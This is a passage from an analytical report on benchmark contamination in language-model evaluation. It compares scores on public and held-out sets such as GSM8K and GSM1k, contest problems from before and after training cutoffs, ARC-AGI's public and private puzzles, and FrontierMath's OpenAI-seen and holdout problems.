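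All six Phi models and nine of the ten Mistral models scored higher on GSM8K than on the unpublished copy, while the leading commercial models had almost no gap between the two scores. A difference in difficulty between the tests would not easily explain this contrast, because models with similar GSM8K scores had different gaps. Gemini 1.0 Pro, Phi-3 Mini 4k and Mistral Medium all scored about 79% on GSM8K, with gaps of −0.1, +4.0 and +3.5 points respectively.

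*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) cites larger drops, of up to 13 points, from an earlier version of the GSM1k preprint. The final paper gives a maximum of 8. One of its charts still shows a 10-point gap for Xwin-Math-7B, but the full results table gives 6, so the chart probably comes from an earlier run.

Automatic marking also adds some noise. The marking program took the last number in each reply as the answer, so a model could lose marks for chatty phrasing. DeepSeek's 7B maths model scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k in the main test, but 76.0% and 69.6% with the second prompt. A formatting failure in the main test had hidden this 6-point gap. When people marked Claude 3 Opus's replies by hand, its scores rose from about 80% and 82% to 95.5% and 95.2%. This removed its apparent advantage on GSM1k, which had been some of the evidence that GSM1k is the easier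 set.

The Scale AI team suggests that the strongest models may show small gaps either because they can solve new problems even if they have trained on GSM8K, or because their developers filter the training data more carefully. The team leans towards the first explanation because Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

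That is plausible, but memorisation also adds fewer points to higher scores, which would produce much the same pattern. If memorised problems explain the 3.5-point gap for Mistral Medium, which scored 75.5% on GSM1k, it must have memorised about 14% of GSM8K. Mistral Large, which scored 85.4% on GSM1k, would gain only about 2 points from memorising the same share. Its measured gap is −0.1 points with a standard error of 1.4, so a 2-point gain isn't clearly ruled out. The small gaps at the frontier are good evidence that those GSM8K scores were barely inflated relative to GSM1k, but weak evidence about what the companies trained on.

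Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times its size.

### Does memorisation predict the gap?

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. The Scale AI team therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems, using the average

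(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a problem and c is the problem's length in characters. Dividing by c allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Models that assigned higher probability to the test problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised the test.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports the strength of this link as 0.36, but describes that number in two inconsistent ways. The abstract calls it Spearman's r², the square of the correlation between two rankings, which would mean that the ranking by probability accounts for 36% of the variation in the ranking by gap. The main text calls it the correlation itself, which would make the share 0.36², or 13%. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits the second reading better, because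 more than 40 of the tested models are open-weight. A correlation of 0.36 would give that p-value with about 36 models, while a correlation of 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) would give it with about 13. On either reading, most of the variation is unexplained.

Some individual models show why:

- Of all the models compared, Mixtral 8x22B assigned the lowest probability to the test problems and its instruction-tuned version assigned the highest, yet their gaps were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
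- Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained specially for maths, had a gap of 7.2 points but assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and the team suspects that this second model passed on information about the correct reasoning.
- The Llemma maths models assigned the test a high probability and had almost no gap. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, so a small leak apparently did no harm.

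The team also suggests benchmark-targeted training and repeated selection as causes, both of which can happen without leaked questions. Noise also weakens the correlation between memorisation and the gaps. The 63 models' gaps have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and most have a standard error between 1 and 2 points, so even a perfect measure of memorisation could not predict them exactly. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that memorisation was unimportant.

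### Retro-holdouts and their four tests

Haimes and colleagues put more work into showing that their new questions matched the old ones. For TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, they created what they call a retro-holdout, a set written after the benchmark's release that could pass for questions held back from the start. Writers following their guide base each new question on a randomly drawn old one, use no facts discovered since the original came out, and include mistakes as often as the original set does. A new set qualifies only if none of four tests finds a difference from the original at the 5% level.

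1. Models trained before the benchmark's release should score about the same on both sets. For the three models used, the differences were 1.2 to 3.3 points, with margins of error of 3 to 8 points.
2. A small language model trained to sort questions into old and new should do no better than chance. It sorted 53.7% correctly, against 50% for guessing.
3. Questions in the new set should resemble one another in meaning about as much as those in the old set do. The researchers compared the average similarity within each set with the averages from 10,000 random reshufflings of the questions.
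4. People should be unable to pick the one new question out of three. After studying ten labelled examples from each set, 23 participants picked it correctly 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard, since a test with few questions or weak models can miss a real difference. The old models were so weak that the researchers had to help them with worked examples and extra attempts. The researchers also had to leave out TruthfulQA's adversarial questions, because its authors had selected those by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 got right, and that version is no longer available. To copy a benchmark's difficulty, researchers need to be able to repeat how its questions were chosen.

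On TruthfulQA, the gaps between scores on the public and new questions reached 16 points, with 13.1 for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The commercial models had almost no gap on GSM8K. This may be because a strong model can work out an arithmetic answer whether or not it has seen the problem, while a question about a misconception mostly tests what the model remembers. In the leak experiments, models also needed far fewer copies to benefit on multiple-choice questions than on written solutions.

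Haimes and colleagues also ran their tests on the 50 sample GSM1k problems that Scale AI had published. The sorting model could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, and the meaning test also showed a difference. However, according to the final GSM1k paper, an earlier version had mistakenly included some problems from an unfinished draft of the set. The 50 samples may therefore have matched GSM8K less well than the set used to test the models.

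### Comparing the rise on both sets

The GSM1k scores come from one round of testing in 2024, but the models were released over more than a year. The table compares earlier and later models from the same developers.

| Earlier model | Later model | Rise on GSM8K (points) | Rise on GSM1k (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (September 2023) | Phi-3 Medium 4k (May 2024) | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) | 37.6 | 38.4 |
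| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023, updated later) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (December 2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10.3 | 9.7 |

The two rises never differ by more than about 3 points, the differences go in both directions, and chance could account for all of them. The largest difference in favour of the public set is for the small Llama models, and it disappears with the second prompt, where the rises are 40.5 and 40.6 points. For these developers, GSM8K measured progress in school arithmetic roughly correctly, even where its scores were several points too high.

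It is harder to tell whether contamination itself grew or shrank. The Phi gap fell from 5.1 points to 2.0 as the models improved, but it rose from 7% to 14% as a share of the problems each model got wrong on GSM1k. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that Microsoft's training data had become cleaner.

Specialised models could give a more misleading picture. Math-Shepherd scored 43.5 points higher than the original Mistral 7B on GSM8K but only 39.0 points higher on GSM1k. With the second prompt, the gains were 38.9 and 32.6 points. This is one of the most extreme cases among the 63 models, so it is weak evidence about the typical one. But the Scale AI team found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. Tracking progress by the highest-scoring small model on that leaderboard could have made progress look faster than it was.

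TruthfulQA provides even less evidence. The inflation fell by 2 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and such a small change in one pair of models doesn't establish a trend.

### GSM1k after 2024

Scale AI kept testing new models on GSM1k for a while, with people reading the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads the company's *Math* leaderboard with 96.6%, followed by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 95.7% and Llama 3.1 405B with 95.6%. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. It has no GSM8K scores, so it doesn't show whether these models do better on the public test. A model that scores 96.6% gets only about 40 of the 1,205 problems wrong, which leaves little room for a higher score on GSM8K.

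The team had promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The problems have been on Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset page since about March 2025. GSM8K is also still in circulation, and at least one base model from 2026 can reproduce problems from it from memory. Any model trained since GSM1k's release may have been trained on both sets, so equal scores on the two would no longer be evidence that its GSM8K score is uncontaminated.

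## Contest problems from before and after a model's training

An unpublished copy like GSM1k is expensive to write and stops being a reliable check once its problems are online. Contests give evaluators new problems for free. The programming site LeetCode holds one every week, the main American school mathematics competitions take place every year, and every problem has a known publication date. Contest problems therefore suit a dated split, which compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its cutoff (the end of its training data).

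In a much-repeated example from 2023, GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older problems from the contest site Codeforces and 0 of 10 recent ones, an observation Truong and colleagues credit to Narayanan and Kapoor, and also to He. Luck is not a serious explanation, because if all 20 problems had been equally hard for GPT-4 and it solved ten, the odds of all ten being the older ones would be about 1 in 185,000. But ten problems per group are too few to show that the groups were equally hard or to measure the size of the effect. A model that solves 75% of older problems would get 10 out of 10 about once in 18 tries. The result also covers only one model on one site, and it doesn't show whether the score fell at GPT-4's training cutoff or at some other date.

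### LiveCodeBench month by month

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Of these, 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only 9 from Codeforces. The researchers tested 52 models, had each one write ten programs per problem, and counted the share of programs that passed every test.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model had the sharpest drop. Its base version solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September, the month DeepSeek released it. With only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points, but a 60-point fall is far larger than that. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, around the time its training data ended. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5%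 on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. That drop is less certain because it is a little under two standard errors, assuming the problems are spread evenly over the months.

Harder contests could also lower the later scores. Every problem in the set was new to GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023. Its monthly scores did not change drastically, so it is unlikely that the contests suddenly became much harder in September. Claude 3's scores had no clear drop either, although its training data ran to August 2023 and could have included four months of the problems. Evidently, a model may not gain much from problems that could have been in its training data, as the experiments on forgetting would suggest.

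The drops are mostly on LeetCode. On AtCoder, scores stayed fairly level for every model, with a possible exception in the first two months. Perhaps people repost LeetCode solutions more widely. The size of the effect on one site is a poor guide to its size on another. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) criticises the original benchmark for relying on LeetCode and for using plain accuracy, which ignores how hard each problem is.

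Jain and colleagues also compared the new problems with HumanEval, an older public set of Python exercises. Base models and commercial models did about equally well on HumanEval and on the easy new problems, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model scored 59.8% on HumanEval and 26.3% on the easy new problems. The 33-billion-parameter version was 4 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval and 16 points behind on LiveCodeBench. The two tests differ in difficulty and style, so contamination may not be the cause. Still, HumanEval scores alone would have suggested in 2024 that open models had nearly caught up with commercial ones.

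### Rewritten problems and control models

*Test of Time* (2025) repeats the LiveCodeBench comparison with 400 problems whose statements OpenAI's o4-mini had rewritten so that the same solution code still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the original versions of problems from after their training cutoffs, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. This would be expected if the models had memorised solutions that they could retrieve only from the original wording, but the rewriting could also have changed how difficult or clear the problems were. In either case, the lack of a drop on problems that a language model has rewritten doesn't rule out contamination, because the rewriting may have removed the evidence.

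Another improvement is to correct for changes in difficulty with control models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) finds that later contests in LiveCodeBench are harder, and it subtracts that effect:

excess drop = (old score − new score) for the tested model − (old score − new score) for the controls

The controls are models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended after the last problem appeared, so any fall in their scores should come from changes in the contests. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, with a cutoff of July 2024, the excess drop is 5.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +11.5. Splitting the problems at April and May 2024 instead gave larger excess drops of 7.9 and 10.3 points. This could mean that the model had learned many solutions from spring 2024 and few from the last weeks before its cutoff, but the researchers sensibly don't claim to have detected contamination.

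The controls may have memorized older problems better than newer ones, because people have had longer to copy the solutions. In that case, the subtraction would remove some of the real effect of contamination along with the difference in difficulty.

### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

The AIME is a two-part qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, with 30 short-answer problems a year. Developers have used its 2024 edition heavily as a benchmark. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2025 edition within days of the exam and compared the results with the models' scores on the 2024 edition. They did the same for HMMT, a harder and less famous tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

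Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. For example, if the top 10% of contestants scored 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should score about 55% on the 2024 problems. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points above their expected 2024 scores, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points above its expected score. The excess was much smaller on HMMT. The researchers conclude that most leading models' AIME 2024 scores are significantly contaminated.

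That is probably right for QwQ-32B-Preview, but the case against the others is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran each model four times per problem and calculated their margins of error as if these were 120 independent answers, but a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. For a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.6 points if the four answers are independent and 9.1 if they always agree. A difference between two years would have a standard error of 6 to 13 points, so an excess of 10 or even 20 could be noise. The number of models above the line adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same 60 problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, every model would score too high on them.

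Models and people find different problems hard. In the 2025 contests, the models averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics. But replacing three combinatorics problems with three number theory problems on a 30-problem exam would raise a score by only about 2 points, so a different mix of topics alone can't produce a gap of 10 to 20 points.

*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) gives one model's accuracy on five years of AIME problems:

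| Exam | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 60.0% |
| 2023 | 57.3% |
| 2024 | 67.9% |
| 2025 | 52.5% |
| 2026, first part only | 56.7% |

The model scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam. But it did no better on the 2022 and 2023 problems, which have been public for longer, than on the first half of the 2026 exam, after accounting for noise. So either the 2024 exam was unusually easy for models, or its popularity as a benchmark made it unusually prominent in their training. Results from one model on 30 problems a year aren't enough to tell which.

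### Later models on new contests

The clearest evidence of progress comes from testing several models on the same contest, held after all of them were finished. None of them can have trained on the problems, and the difficulty is the same for all. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, both held in February 2025, allow this comparison.

| Model | Release | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
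| o1 (medium effort) | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% |

The score on unseen AIME problems rose by 70 points in seven months, as developers began training models to reason at length before answering. At that exceptional pace, a score inflated by 10 to 20 points would have made a model look only a month or two ahead of its real ability. Contamination can't explain the rise, because the problems did not exist when the models were trained, though practice on earlier contests of the same type surely contributed.

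Proof contests are harder because the model must write a full argument, which people then grade. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update from the MathArena team, the best model released before the March 2025 US olympiad scored just under 5% on it. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before the March 2026 olympiad, scored 47% on that one. The problems differ from year to year, but a change in difficulty can't plausibly explain so large a rise. The team also entered models in the December 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the official jury graded the papers. A DeepSeek model with additional software to refine its proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants.

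Small models have improved as well. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model released in mid-2025 scored 31.9% on HMMT 2026. GPT-4o scored 5.8% on the previous year's tournament. So models now reach scores on new problems that earlier models reached only on old ones, if at all.

It's harder to tell whether the gap between old and new problems has shrunk. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, but OpenAI released it in April, two months after those contests, so its result isn't a clean test of new problems. Scores this high also leave almost no room for a gap. On coding, *InteractBench* (2026) sorts interactive programming problems by year and finds no sudden drop for six newer models or settings, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The check is blunt because each point on its curves averages all problems from a given year onwards, which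 smooths out a drop at the end of a model's training data.

Difficulty matters most for these strong models. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, sorted contest problems by a standard difficulty rating. Several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5, while the best score at level 6 was GPT-5's 69%, on a small sample. If a 30-problem exam had three level 6 problems in place of level 5 ones, a model with those success rates would score 2 or 3 percentage points lower, so a gap of that size between two years is not evidence of contamination.

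### When a new problem is not really new

A model's stated cutoff usually describes pre-training, and developers may add newer material afterwards. They often use contest problems to teach models to reason, since a program can check the answers. DAPO, a public set of maths problems for this later stage of training, overlaps with 53 of the 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026. Nearly all of these are from 2022 and 2023, and they make up almost all of those years' exams. *Seirênes* warns that other public training sets may contain AIME 2024. A model's release date is therefore a safer dividing line than its cutoff, and Jain and colleagues used it where developers had not published a cutoff. Commercial developers can still update a model after its release, and Balunovic and colleagues reduce this risk by testing within a few days of each contest.

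New problems may also resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easier problems that strong models would probably have solved anyway. But such matches can raise a weaker model's score on the new exam and make the gap between its scores on old and new exams look smaller than it should.

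After a contest, the organisers publish the problems, MathArena posts them as a dataset, and the next generation of models can train on them. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, 8 points higher than o3-mini. But GPT-5 came out six months after the exam and may have seen the problems, whereas o3-mini can't have.

### ArxivRoll's tests from new research papers

Contests mostly cover mathematics and programming. Liang, Yu and colleagues try to extend the idea to eight fields, from physics to economics, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (AAAI 2026). Their system, ArxivRoll, builds a private test every six months from recent research papers and publishes it after use. A program turns passages from the papers into multiple-choice questions. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, return missing sentences to the right gaps, or pick the next sentence.

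To measure how far public scores overstate ability, Liang and colleagues pair public benchmarks with private tests from the same field and calculate, for each pair,

(public score − private score) / average of the two scores

They average this over the pairs and add a similar term for benchmarks without a partner. A model with 60% on a public benchmark and 20% on its private partner would get 40/40 = 1. They interpret values above 1 as overestimation of more than 100%. Of the 14 models they report, Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest result, 0.48, and Qwen2.5 72B has the highest, 1.41.

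The numbers don't support that reading. School arithmetic problems and shuffled sentences are different tasks, so a model with no contamination could easily score 60% on one and 25% on the other. A matched copy, like the one of GSM8K, is meant to avoid this problem.

The scoring method is a second problem, because the researchers cut off every answer after 50 tokens and required an exact match. A model that explains its choice first may be cut off before stating it. Guessing would score about 25% on a sentence-ordering question with four options, but Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 3%, depending on the field. On the computer science papers, Qwen3 14B scored 4.7%, while the smaller 8-billion-parameter version scored 31.0%. Qwen2.5 72B, the supposed worst case, scored 20.5% on the same papers, below both guessing and the 27.6% of its 7-billion-parameter version. Formatting probably explains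 much of its record result.

Liang and colleagues also claim that the overestimation often grows as models improve, which would be trend inflation, but their figures are mixed. For the small Phi models, the value falls from 1.21 for the first version to 0.62 for Phi-2, then rises to 1.27 for Phi-3-mini. For Llama, it falls from 1.14 (Llama 2 7B) to 0.74 (Llama 3 8B) and 0.67 (Llama 3.1 8B). For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, it barely changes.

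The test is more useful for ranking models. Its ranking on sentence-ordering questions correlates at 0.76 with Chatbot Arena's, and rebuilding the test 32 times from the same papers typically changed one model's score by less than a point. However, this edition draws on papers from 2024, and several of the tested models came out in 2025. Those models may have been trained on the papers, which contain the answers, even though the questions themselves were private.

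Because each edition has the same format, an evaluator could make a better comparison by giving one model an expired edition and a new one. The shared format would remove most of the difference in difficulty, so a higher score on the older edition would be fair evidence of contamination. Liang and colleagues report results for only one edition, so their figures don't yet allow this comparison.

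## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: scores on questions with different degrees of secrecy

The ARC-AGI puzzles allow the same-format comparison that ArxivRoll's figures lack, because each of the first two versions has public, semi-private and private puzzles in one format. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured input and output grids, plus one or more inputs without outputs. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and produce each missing output exactly, within two attempts.

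### Who sees the puzzles, and how well the sets match

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the first version of ARC-AGI has 400 easy public puzzles for training, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, one public, one semi-private and one private. Competition entries, which are scored on the private set, run offline on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles at about $0.20 per puzzle. That score can't be compared with those of commercial models, which use far more computing power and are never tested on the private set.

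The public and private sets were only loosely matched in ARC-AGI-1. Two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, while a separate study gave each public evaluation puzzle to ten online workers, so the results can't be compared directly. The ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets include only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved in testing. ARC Prize Foundation now accepts a new high score from an outside team only if the team's public and semi-private scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

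### Systems with both scores

Few systems have scores on both public and private sets, partly because the foundation reports record scores only on the hidden sets. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, finds drops of 10 to 20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both scores.

The table's ARC-AGI-1 scores come from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from two papers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that combines several commercial models, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* covers an open-weight model. The standard errors use the formula from the first section.

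| System | Version and date | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020 winner) | 1, 2024 | 39% | 17% | +22 | 4.5 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 1, 2024 | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 1, 2024 | 21% | 14% | +7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1, 2024 | 9% | 5% | +4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1, 2024 | 8% | 4.5% | +3.5 | 2.5 |
| Land's system | 2, February 2026 | 76.1% | 72.9% | +3.2 | 5.6 |
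| Open-weight model | 2, November 2026 | 44.5% | 44.0% | +0.5 | 6.4 |

The three plain language models' gaps between public and semi-private scores differ in points but are similar in log-odds, between 0.5 and 0.6. An easier public set would produce this pattern without any contamination. The same difference in difficulty would explain about 13 points of icecuber's 22-point gap, and the rest may reflect its author's access to the public puzzles while building it. But Greenblatt's system scored 43% on the semi-private set, where that difference would imply 29%. Systems evidently differ in which puzzles are hard for them, so one system's gap does not reliably show how the sets differ in difficulty.

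Chance alone could easily produce both ARC-AGI-2 gaps. Land ran the public test himself, at about half the cost per puzzle of the official run, and warns against reading much into the comparison. The small sets make the foundation's 3-point limit stricter than it looks. If the puzzles in each set were drawn independently from one pool, a system with no special advantage on either set would exceed the limit more often than not. Land's gap is slightly above the limit, but his score still appears on the official leaderboard.

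These scores can't show whether the gap has grown, because no system in the table appears at two dates and the older and newer pairs use different versions of the benchmark. For the top commercial models, most published scores are from the semi-private set.

Mixing public and semi-private scores can also understate progress. The survey describes ARC-AGI-1 as rising from 39% in 2020 to 93% in 2026, but the first score, from icecuber, is on public puzzles and the second, from Claude Opus 4.6, is on semi-private ones. Icecuber scored 17% on semi-private puzzles, so the rise on that set is 76 points rather than 54.

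### From 3% to 92.5% on unposted puzzles

The best systems could hardly solve any of ARC-AGI-2 when it was new. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that as of May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the semi-private set of the first version and 3.0% on that of the second. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because both sets were semi-private. The paper treats anything below 5% as noise, so o3's starting score on the second version was effectively zero.

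Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% in early 2026, and ARC Prize's results include a score of 92.5% in July 2026. Scores rose almost 90 points in the 14 months to July 2026 on puzzles that nobody had posted, so ordinary contamination from web pages can't have caused the rise.

Developers may still have trained their models for this kind of puzzle, and the foundation believes this is happening. Its review of the year's competition (ARC Prize, 2025) cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives models the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers have in ARC. The foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. It thinks this familiarity also helps models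 solve the hidden puzzles, but it can't say by how much or whether developers trained on the data deliberately.

The colour names are good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, as expected after years of public puzzles, code and papers. They don't show that the data included hidden puzzles, and knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve one. The foundation worries that exposure to the public puzzles improves scores on the hidden ones. ARC-AGI-2 is very vulnerable to this because it has about nine public puzzles for every semi-private one and the sets are meant to be alike. Some of the 90 points may therefore reflect skill at ARC puzzles that wouldn't carry over to other reasoning problems.

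The third version reduces this problem by making the public and hidden sets different. Its puzzles are small games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the public games as a demonstration. The hidden games have a broader range of mechanics and little overlap with the public ones. Practice on the public games should therefore help less on the hidden ones, but because the sets differ, a gap between the two scores is of little use for detecting contamination.

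### The same puzzles with a different harness

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the harness, and ARC Prize Foundation uses two. Its standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, such as preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

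Both scores come from the same model, so training data can't explain the 37-point difference. Neither score is wrong, but the standard one is fairer for comparing developers. A chart that switched harnesses would show a jump even if the model stayed the same.

Results on the public games are more confusing. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents that can write and run code on the 25 public games, and in its last experiments they came close to a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the study, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in a table that OpenAI published with Astra. The public games are the harder ones, so the gap is unlikely to be due to an easier test.

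The remaining explanations are the coding tools and familiarity with the games. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so its training data may include descriptions of them. The researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but they acknowledge that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. Someone would have to run the same agent on the private games to separate the two explanations.

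Harness effects are large on the older puzzles as well. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, raised Gemini 3 Pro's semi-private score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, an unreleased preview of o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports an ARC-AGI-1 score of 53% for the released model at its medium setting.

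### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that specialists wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model can run Python code and must submit a definite answer, such as a large integer, that a program can check and that is almost impossible to guess. The original benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and Tier 4 added 50 very hard ones in July 2025. Epoch published 12 of the 350 as examples.

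OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of about 50 problems for which it would get only the statements.

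According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, this is what OpenAI had by early 2026:

| Set | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The Tier 4 holdout is a stronger safeguard than the holdout in Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI can read all the problems and so could in principle produce its own solutions to the 53 held out.

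Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. In December, OpenAI presented o3 with a score of about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch then disclosed in an updated paper that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but didn't yet explain who owned the problems or could read them. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the late disclosure. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that six mathematicians who had contributed to the benchmark did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access.

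Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. In a later, more self-critical statement, Epoch said that the contract required OpenAI's permission for a public announcement but did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

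Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff had described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", and one of them said that the company hadn't used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders can't check this. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't rule out other uses, such as picking whichever version of a model scores best on them.

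The holdout wasn't finished when OpenAI announced o3's score, so it couldn't be used to settle the argument about o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported this as a discrepancy with OpenAI's claim. The discrepancy is weak evidence of contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for such differences: OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290. The released o3 also scored well below the preview on ARC-AGI-1,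 whose puzzles OpenAI did not own.

### Scores on seen and held-out problems

Epoch has since compared how several OpenAI models perform on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on the holdout problems. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count the problems the model solved at least once in two runs. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro.

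| Model and set | Seen by OpenAI | Held out | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (October 2025) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 (January 2026) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 (March 2026) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 | 14 |
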